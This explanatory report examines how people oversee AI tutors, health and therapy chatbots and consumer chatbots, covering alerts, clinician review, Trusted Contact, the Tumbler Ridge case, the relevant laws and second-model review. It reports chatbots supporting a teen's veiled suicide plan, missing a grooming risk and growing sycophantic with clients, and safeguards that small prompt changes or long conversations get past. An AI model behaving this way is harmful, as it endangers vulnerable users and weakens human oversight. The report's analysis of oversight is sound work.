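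Meanwhile the alert has gone to the DSL's confirmed address, where it may wait because nobody is on duty. If she opens her email at 8 a.m., the alert is 11 hours old. If the girl had written on a Friday evening, it would be 59 hours old by Monday morning, and in the summer holidays it could go unread for weeks. The school and the developer can meet the standards by agreeing that someone will be alerted within a minute, because the timescale covers only sending the alert, not reading it.

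If the DSL does see it at 9.10, she has the girl's exact words, which most teachers can't provide, and perhaps the file. She can call the police or the council's out-of-hours social workers. But she can't see the girl or ask whether Dean is in the next room, and ringing the house could make things worse. At school, staff could have kept the girl with them while they decided.

The girl may also be using **a general chatbot** on her phone. The standards cover products that companies market to schools or that schools make available. Under them, moderation should continue when a pupil uses her school account on her own device, but a personal account with a consumer chatbot has no link to the school, so the DSL will hear nothing. Some consumer chatbots can alert a parent, which might help many children but could be dangerous for this one.

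Schools can deal with the unattended inbox fairly cheaply. Several could share a trained person who is on call at night, or the tutor could tell pupils that no one at school will read an alert before morning and give them a phone number that someone will answer right away. A school can also send a test alert each term, at 9 p.m. rather than while the system is being installed.

### False alarms from monitoring software

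For years, American schools have used software that scans pupils' messages and documents in school accounts and sends automatic alerts about signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025, the Associated Press published its analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a product called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

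*Keeping children safe in education* says teachers should report any concern, so by that standard a large number of false alarms is not obviously a failure. A designated safeguarding lead who found that every report was serious would suspect her staff of waiting too long. About 400 of the 1,200 alerts in Lawrence deserved somebody's attention. But 1,200 alerts in ten months is about four a day, and a person who has just dismissed three alerts about history essays may skim the fourth.

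The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on who responds. A counsellor can clear up a misunderstanding about an essay in a few minutes. In Tennessee, the AP reported, software flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl had made in an online chat. Police arrested the girl, and her mother said that officers strip-searched her daughter, who spent the night in a cell. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital admissions. Some of those admissions may have saved a child's life, but we can't tell from the total how many did, or how many harmed the child.

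None of these figures includes the children the software missed. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2023 that some school staff credited such software with finding suicidal pupils they would otherwise have overlooked, but that its accuracy was unclear. An AI tutor can take the whole conversation into account, so it should be better than a scanner that looks for alarming words at telling an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* from a pupil's own despair. A district could test this by having counsellors read a random sample of the conversations that triggered no alert.

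### Whether watched pupils stop confiding

Critics argue that monitoring drives away the children it is meant to protect. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, nearly six in ten pupils agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online. If our pupil learns that the tutor reports to the school, she may say nothing, or take her troubles to a chatbot on her phone where no adult will see them. The survey relied on pupils' own accounts, and some of what they held back was probably jokes and gossip, but the result still gives schools a reason to worry.

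Teachers can't promise secrecy either, and children confide in them anyway. Some children speak because they want an adult to act. A pupil who knows that serious messages reach the DSL can use the tutor to tell someone without saying it aloud, which might suit a girl who has tried twice to stay behind after maths and lost her nerve. This works only if the school has explained the arrangement beforehand, in words a 12-year-old understands. Under the Information Commissioner's code for children's services, children should also know when someone is monitoring them.

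The reply is weaker as a defence of reporting on every pupil. A teacher passes on one conversation, and the child knows which one, whereas the engagement reports summarise every pupil's use, including that of a boy who mentioned his parents' arguments and needed no follow-up. A school could keep the alerts for danger and limit the routine reports to how long pupils use the tutor, with the DSL looking at emotional content only when there is a specific concern. The school might miss some patterns that develop slowly, but pupils would have less reason to move their conversations elsewhere.

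## Putting clinicians behind an AI health tool

A safeguarding lead alerted by an AI tutor joins the conversation late, but some health services involve a person much sooner. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person reviews every AI output, before it takes effect or soon after. In a human-on-the-loop design, software monitors every conversation, while people review a selected part and adjust the system. The more of each conversation a clinician reads, the fewer patients she can cover, so every developer has to decide what clinicians can safely skip.

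### A doctor rates every message

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service in which members put medical questions to doctors. In 2024 it added an AI agent called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes and evaluates Mo. The patient chooses whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If the patient chooses Mo, a GP follows the chat and must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any point, and it doesn't come back. If she hides one of its messages, she has to take over. At the end she reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm Mo's advice or add to it.

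Over three weeks in autumn 2024, patients started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active. The software sent 41% to people because they concerned insurance or paperwork or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to a random half of the rest, and 298 patients completed a chat with it. The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three more. They found a potentially dangerous inaccuracy in one conversation but judged none dangerous overall. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied (4.58 out of 5, against 4.42), though only a fifth of all patients gave a rating. Alan paid for the study and employs five of its six authors.

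The GPs who supervised Mo also graded it, so a message with an error the GP overlooked was counted as good. A second doctor, grading the same chats without seeing the first doctor's grades, could have shown how many errors the supervisors missed.

A patient could also read all of Mo's advice in under six minutes, before the GP's fifteen-minute deadline for rating any of it. Mo typically answered in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. The GP's own message at the end is probably the better safeguard.

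Lizée and colleagues did not measure whether Mo saved the doctors any time. Since every conversation needs a GP on duty, the number of doctors still limits the number of patients, and Mo was available only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m.

### Staff monitor every reply during a trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder had unlimited use of it for four weeks, while a control group of 104 had no access. When Therabot detected talk of suicide, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff also checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate.

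Scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the control group, and a fall of five counts as clinically meaningful. Dartmouth calls the improvement comparable to outpatient therapy, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a therapist, and participants knew which group they were in. The trial also tested the chatbot and its staff together, so it doesn't show how safe Therabot would be without the staff.

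In a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, or about 26,000 in total. Staff therefore intervened about once every 900 messages. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, concluded that no such system was ready to work in mental health on its own, and that a team has to be able to intervene, possibly right away.

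His colleague Nicholas Jacobson conceded in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) that "one of the things that doesn't scale well is humans". He estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If those 1,600 patients wrote to Therabot as much as the trial's participants did, a provider checking every reply would have about 416,000 to read, or more than 20 a minute over eight weeks of full working days.

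Jacobson seems to regard this level of checking as temporary. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, he asks for close human supervision during trials and continued monitoring after release. Therabot is still in trials. In July, Kelly (2026) reported in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* that it was in beta testing, with several more trials finishing or about to start. Valley News (2026) reported that it was still not available to the public in August.

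### A physician signs off the advice

Google's g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice, so a doctor doesn't have to be present while patients type and can cover more of them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three AI agents. One interviews the patient by text, draws up possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. Another checks each reply before the patient sees it and revises any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. The third writes up the case and drafts a message with the diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads the write-up and draft message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

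Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
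| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewer gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

In the first three rows, g-AMIE does best or is level with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But Google designed g-AMIE for this task. The clinicians had no training in it, and doctors are used to telling patients what they think. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

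The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a physician's signature, which makes her accountable for the advice but doesn't guarantee that her edits improve it. When reviewers edited g-AMIE's cases, they improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were usually good already, so there was more room to make them worse than better. The reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, but independent evaluators thought they had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

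Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. One physician could therefore handle about two-thirds more patients, a useful gain but small compared with Jacobson's 1,600. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google and a Boston hospital then tried AMIE, the system behind g-AMIE, with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, so the safeguards were stricter. A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, with her camera and microphone off. She was to stop the chat if she saw a danger to anyone, serious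 distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

The physicians didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats. They commented on three, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, and their chats might have needed stopping more often.

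Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see a clinician. Eight weeks later, doctors established the final diagnosis from the records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included it in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which plan was whose found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient and consult the records. They also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

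In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Sending clinicians the conversation achieves little unless they also get time to read it. Live supervision avoids that problem, but it takes a physician's full attention for one patient, so it is realistic only in a small study.

### Clinicians review a selection

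Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, has gone furthest in deciding which AI conversations clinicians can skip. Clients had 352,649 conversations with its AI coach between therapy sessions over about ten months, and clinicians review only a subset. Scult and colleagues describe the arrangement as having three layers. None of the five authors is independent of Grow Therapy, since three work for it, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research.

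The first layer is the coach's design. Psychologists wrote its instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis, and require it to refer clients to their therapists for these. Grow Therapy tests each new version on simulated clients. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that she is taking more of her medication than her doctor prescribed.

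The second layer is a separate safety model that checks the client's message for signs of danger while the coach writes its reply. If a client mentions conflict with a partner, the system may ask whether she feels safe at home. If she expresses active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the chat, displays a crisis line and notifies her treating therapist, who decides whether to restore access. A consumer chatbot usually has no treating therapist to notify. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations with the coach and switch the coach off. Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists respond to an alert. In a much smaller pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed a call.

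In the third layer, another model scores every finished conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and sycophancy. Psychologists and clinical social workers then review some of the conversations. They prioritize those with a safety event and review a larger share of those that scored low or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

These reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's threshold. They also saw the coach siding with clients in their conflicts instead of helping them consider their own part. This was partly because the coach increasingly took on a client's emotional stance as her version of events built up in its memory over many turns. Grow Therapy reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see, and the coach's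 sycophancy scores improved, though Scult and colleagues don't say by how much.

A reviewer who approved messages one at a time could easily have missed this. The remedy, a shorter memory, has a drawback, though. If the woman in the divorce case were using this coach, it would be less likely to build on three weeks of complaints about her husband. But it would also be less able to detect when she was repeating its own opinion, which she would still remember.

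The automated scores might not reveal the problem either. Scult and colleagues report that in 64.9% of conversations, clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act by the end. If the coach talked a woman into seeing a lawyer, her conversation would count towards that figure.

### Whether checking everything is safest

Scult and colleagues defend Grow Therapy's approach against the objection that somebody should read everything. They argue that people are poor at watching for rare events, and that even highly motivated people struggle after about half an hour. They cite research by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewing its output becomes more like Mackworth's test. The reviewer may also develop automation bias, a tendency to accept a usually reliable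 machine's output.

Reading chats differs somewhat from Mackworth's task because a reviewer can take a break and reread a message, while his volunteers couldn't pause the pointer or look back at it. Alan's GPs also have to rate each message, which at least requires a decision. The vigilance research is therefore a good reason to limit how long a reviewer works, but a weaker reason to give up full review. In the g-AMIE test, which is closer to the real task, reviewers edited freely and often made the diagnoses worse, which doesn't suggest simple automation bias. A service could measure its own reviewers' vigilance by slipping invented bad replies into their queue and counting how many they catch.

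Selective review has a different weakness, because nobody reads the conversations the filter misses. Suppose a tired clinician who reads everything catches 60% of harmful replies, and a fresh one who reads only flagged conversations catches 90% of the harmful replies in them. Selective review then catches more only if the filter flags more than two-thirds of the harmful replies (0.6 ÷ 0.9).

Grow Therapy's main result doesn't show what share of the problems its filter catches. Reviewers confirmed lower quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in the others, so flagging clearly helps them use their time well. But there may be far more unflagged conversations. If the software flags one in ten, the flagged ones contain only about 31% of the problems, even at four times the rate. They contain most of the problems only if it flags more than one in five. Scult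 and colleagues say that flagging captures a substantial proportion of quality concerns, but they don't report the share of conversations that the software flagged or the number that clinicians read.

Only the random sample can show what the filter misses, and it has to be large. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contains a serious problem, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, clinicians would have to read about 3,000. That is feasible for a company with 350,000 conversations, which could include about 350 with serious problems at that rate.

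Full review makes most sense in a small trial, where nobody yet knows what goes wrong, and for decisions such as prescriptions, where a physician can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Selective review is more realistic for everyday coaching on a large scale, provided the company reads a large random sample and publishes its findings. Even selective review is expensive. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection, Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, writes that the company paid for a safety committee with an outside physician as chair, a doctoral-level head of monitoring and a large supporting staff. She warns that if safety work costs too much, companies may be tempted to behave as if they were unregulated.

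### What to ask before recommending a tool

Suppose the therapist in the divorce case is thinking of recommending a coach like this to his clients. Scult and colleagues suggest asking how clinicians contribute to the design, the live monitoring and the later review, and what has changed as a result. He could put more specific questions to the company:

- How many conversations did clinicians read last month, and how many of those did they pick at random? "Clinicians oversee the system" could mean 3,000 or three.
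- What did the random sample find? A company that can't answer doesn't know what its filter misses.
- Who gets an alert at 11 p.m. on a Saturday? If it goes to the therapist's own inbox, he may be taking on a duty he can't meet.
- What was the last mistake your reviewers found, and what did you change? A good answer is as specific as the coach's memory.
- Can I read my client's conversations, and has she agreed to that?
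- Who tested the tool, and did they test it without the staff who watched over it in the trial?

Even with good answers to all of these questions, the coach still wouldn't be a good idea for this client right now. She would describe her husband to it partly in her therapist's words, and if it agreed with her, that would look like a second opinion.

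## Alerting a person when a chatbot user is in danger

Unlike Grow Therapy's AI coach, a consumer chatbot usually has nobody to notify when a user is suicidal, even if the user has a therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

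A human therapist who had read those messages would have had to consider breaking confidentiality. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, the companies that make general chatbots don't follow this standard. OpenAI has since begun to alert some users' friends and parents, and it tells the police about some users who threaten others.

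### Who could receive an alert

| Recipient | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpline | Trained staff, often available all night | The chatbot usually just displays the number, so the user has to call |
| A contact the user chose | Knows the user, who agreed to this in advance | Has no training, may be asleep, and may be part of the problem |
| Parent | Responsible for the child and often in the same house | May be the person the child is afraid of |
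| Police | Can go to the address and protect other people | Can frighten or detain someone who was never dangerous |

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess suicide risk. Of the four recipients, a helpline comes closest to providing this connection, but only if the user rings it.

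A contact the user has chosen can act without being asked, though the choice can go out of date. Suppose the woman in the divorce case named her husband as her contact two years ago. If she now writes something desperate, the alert goes to the man she is thinking of leaving. She could have changed the contact, but people rarely think of such settings while their marriage is breaking up.

Who should receive the alert also depends on who is in danger. A friend can sit with someone who is suicidal but can't do much to protect a stranger the user has threatened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier OpenAI policy that made this distinction. Under that policy, ChatGPT steered users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, while human reviewers read conversations about harming others and could report an imminent threat to the police.

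### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional alert for adults in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. Software looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
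4. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks them to check in, and links to advice on sensitive conversations. It includes no details of the chat.

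The fourth step, warning the user, is the most thoughtful part of the design because it gives the user a chance to contact the friend first. A friend would probably rather hear from the user than from a company. But the warning also gives a user who doesn't want help time to remove the contact, which the settings always allow. OpenAI doesn't explain whether an alert already under review would still go out if the user did this.

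The contact learns much less than a school's safeguarding lead, who may see a pupil's exact words. A friend who reads that self-harm "came up" can't tell a passing remark from a plan, and will have to ask. Withholding the details from a friend still seems right, since fewer people would sign up if what they wrote in a crisis might be forwarded to someone they know.

The one-hour target covers only the review. A contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning, so the helpline number that ChatGPT displays matters more for someone in immediate danger.

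### Whether users know about it

For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked how users find out about Trusted Contact. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked. A producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account in September and saw no mention of the feature during the process. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

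These findings come from one new account and a handful of existing users, but OpenAI's replies don't contradict them. A spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone typing seems to be in serious distress. She reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her charity runs peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in the year, members asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

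Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is more doubtful. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and those who have never told anyone may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion that they name a friend. She adds that a chatbot can't help a patient work out whom to name the way a trained clinician can. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

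Whiteside's and Lockman's views are compatible. The members of Whiteside's groups already talk to other people about suicide, but someone as private as Rottenberg might never have named a contact. OpenAI could reach more people like her by asking every new user to name one during setup, when the question is no more alarming than a request for an emergency contact on a doctor's form.

### Whether chatbots recognise the danger

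An alert also depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. All ten bots that Clark tested in 2025 responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But when he posed as a depressed 15-year-old who wanted to "cross over" and join her AI friends "in eternity", three of them supported the plan. One companion bot responded enthusiastically to the idea of her joining it. Clark thinks the three may not have detected the euphemism for suicide.

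When a 14-year-old boy said that a teacher ten years older had asked him out, six of the ten bots also missed the danger and didn't suggest telling an adult. They all did when he was afraid of enemies at school, so they could give the advice but failed to identify the teacher's invitation as a reason to give it.

The *Forensic Violations* editorial cites research from 2025 in which small changes to a prompt, or just a longer conversation, got past a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm. In the newer SIM-VAIL tests, chatbots' replies also became more concerning as conversations went on. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem with long conversations, and in May 2026 it announced updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Clark's euphemism would be a good test of current models, because people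 don't always use the word "suicide".

### How many alarms would be false

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The figure doesn't measure how many people are in danger, because it leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide, and "potential" intent may include people who are not at serious risk.

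The 0.15% figure is still a reasonable starting point for an example. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are in danger this week. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of them, which gives 1,350 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which gives 9,985 false alarms. Only about 12% of the flags (1,350 of 11,335) are correct, even though the detector seems accurate, because so few users are in danger.

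If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the week's flags take about 945 hours, which is full-time work for about 24 people. For 900 million users it would take more than 21,000 reviewers, and OpenAI describes its own team as small. The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference:

| Users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
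| 1% | 9,985 | 12% | 945 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 57% | 196 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 93% | 121 hours |

OpenAI's real detector may well be nearer the lower rows. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of users could hardly produce an estimate of 0.15%, unless the company corrected for the errors afterwards. But even those rows are based on a detector that catches 90% of the people in danger, and a stricter detector usually misses more of them. If it caught only 60%, it would miss 600 people instead of 150.

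Having people review alarms before the company alerts anyone outside it makes those alerts more likely to be right. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms and mistakenly confirm 10% of the false ones. At the 1% rate, they would send 1,215 justified alerts and about 1,000 unjustified ones, so 55% would be right. That might be good enough for a message asking a friend to check in, since a mistake would lead to an awkward conversation. It would be too low for sending police to someone's door, and is far higher than necessary for displaying a helpline number.

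Because Trusted Contact is optional, it needs fewer reviewers but reaches fewer people. If 5% of users had named a contact, reviewers would have about 570 flags to consider for an alert, which would take them 47 hours. But at most about 68 of the 1,500 people in danger would have a contact whom OpenAI could alert, and probably fewer if people at risk are less likely to sign up. OpenAI could publish the real percentage of users who have named a contact without revealing anything about individual users.

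### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify the parent in rare cases where its software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, and it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

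Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). In August, the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company now automatically puts users into a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI still has no parent to notify unless the family links the parent's and teenager's accounts. Teenagers whose parents pay little attention to what they do online are probably the least likely to have a linked account, and any teenager can open a different chatbot.

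The lack of an alert also doesn't mean that all is well. In October 2026, the American charity Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

When a conversation suggests that a child is in danger at home, as with the child whose mother's boyfriend hits her, OpenAI's reviewers could at least hold back the alert and show the child a helpline instead.

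### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, five of them students, at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but didn't refer it to the police because they had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

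Other accounts describe more disagreement inside the company. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's appeal for OpenAI to disclose what it knew, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it. It also reports OpenAI's argument that referring users to the police too often could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced. The false alarms from school monitoring software show that this concern is reasonable, but the company had to weigh it against the danger to other people.

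British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's argument that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the attack. The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company, and that every allegation about who overruled whom is untested. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how serious the warning was.

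Even on OpenAI's own account, the threshold would miss people who are still at an early stage, because it requires imminence and an attack eight months away is hardly "imminent". The ban stopped the attacker from using one account, but no one who knew the attacker learned why, so nobody was in a position to help. A teacher in England would have had to pass the same messages on, however doubtful they seemed.

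OpenAI says in its letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that staff can refer a user even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, method or time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. Parents now get an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, which partly addresses the problem of bans that nobody hears about.

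### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million of them, so the threshold still seems to be high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't compare the figure with earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to an arrest. The total alone can't confirm OpenAI's claim that the referrals are disrupting violent plots.

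One of its two examples is in dispute. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police, citing a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators should ask for the replies, because a remark can mean something different if the chatbot suggested it or if it was part of a story.

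OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To judge OpenAI's referrals to the police, readers would need to know how many the police considered justified, how long the company took to make them, and how many attackers it later found among users it had reviewed but not referred.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which are broadly AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

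New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws therefore require companies to tell the user about a helpline, as ChatGPT had already done for Rottenberg, but neither requires them to alert anyone else. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, wants Congress to go further. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, he calls for "clear pathways to human care" as well as referrals to hotlines, and for developers to report serious incidents.

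A law requiring companies to alert a third person would be hard to write, because the best person to alert for one user could be dangerous to another. Lawmakers could more easily require companies to let every adult name a trusted contact during setup, and to publish how many do. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Those reports will show how often chatbots displayed a helpline number, but not how many users called it. Helplines could find that out by asking callers where they got the number.

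## Asking a second AI model

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't pay people to read more than a small fraction of what its chatbot writes, but it can afford to use a second AI model to review all of it. Users can also get a second opinion by pasting one chatbot's reply into another.

Suppose the woman in the divorce case asks her AI companion whether her husband ever really cared about her, and it replies that he probably didn't. There are five ways to use AI to check that reply.

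| Method | What the second party sees | How independent it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same model again | In the same chat, everything, including its first answer. In a new chat, whatever the user pastes in | Very little. The training is the same, so mostly chance separates the answers |
| One model plays several roles | The whole case and what the other roles have written | Same knowledge, but each role has instructions to look for something different |
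| Different models vote | The question, usually without the other answers | Depends on how differently their developers trained them |
| Models debate | The question and each other's arguments | Like a vote at first, then less as they read one another |
| A separate model judges the reply | The question and the finished reply | Depends on its training, and a persuasive reply may sway it |

Asking again in a new chat can reveal a fluke, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If four of five new replies say that the husband may well have cared, the first reply was probably a fluke. If all five say he didn't, they may reflect how she describes him. Models that debate can also adopt the first speaker's view, as a peer group can, so each should commit to an answer before reading the others. Grow Therapy's safety model is closest to the last row, though it checks the client's messages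 instead of the coach's replies.

### Why a vote needs independent errors

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each model is wrong in 10% of cases. The majority is wrong whenever at least two of the models are wrong.

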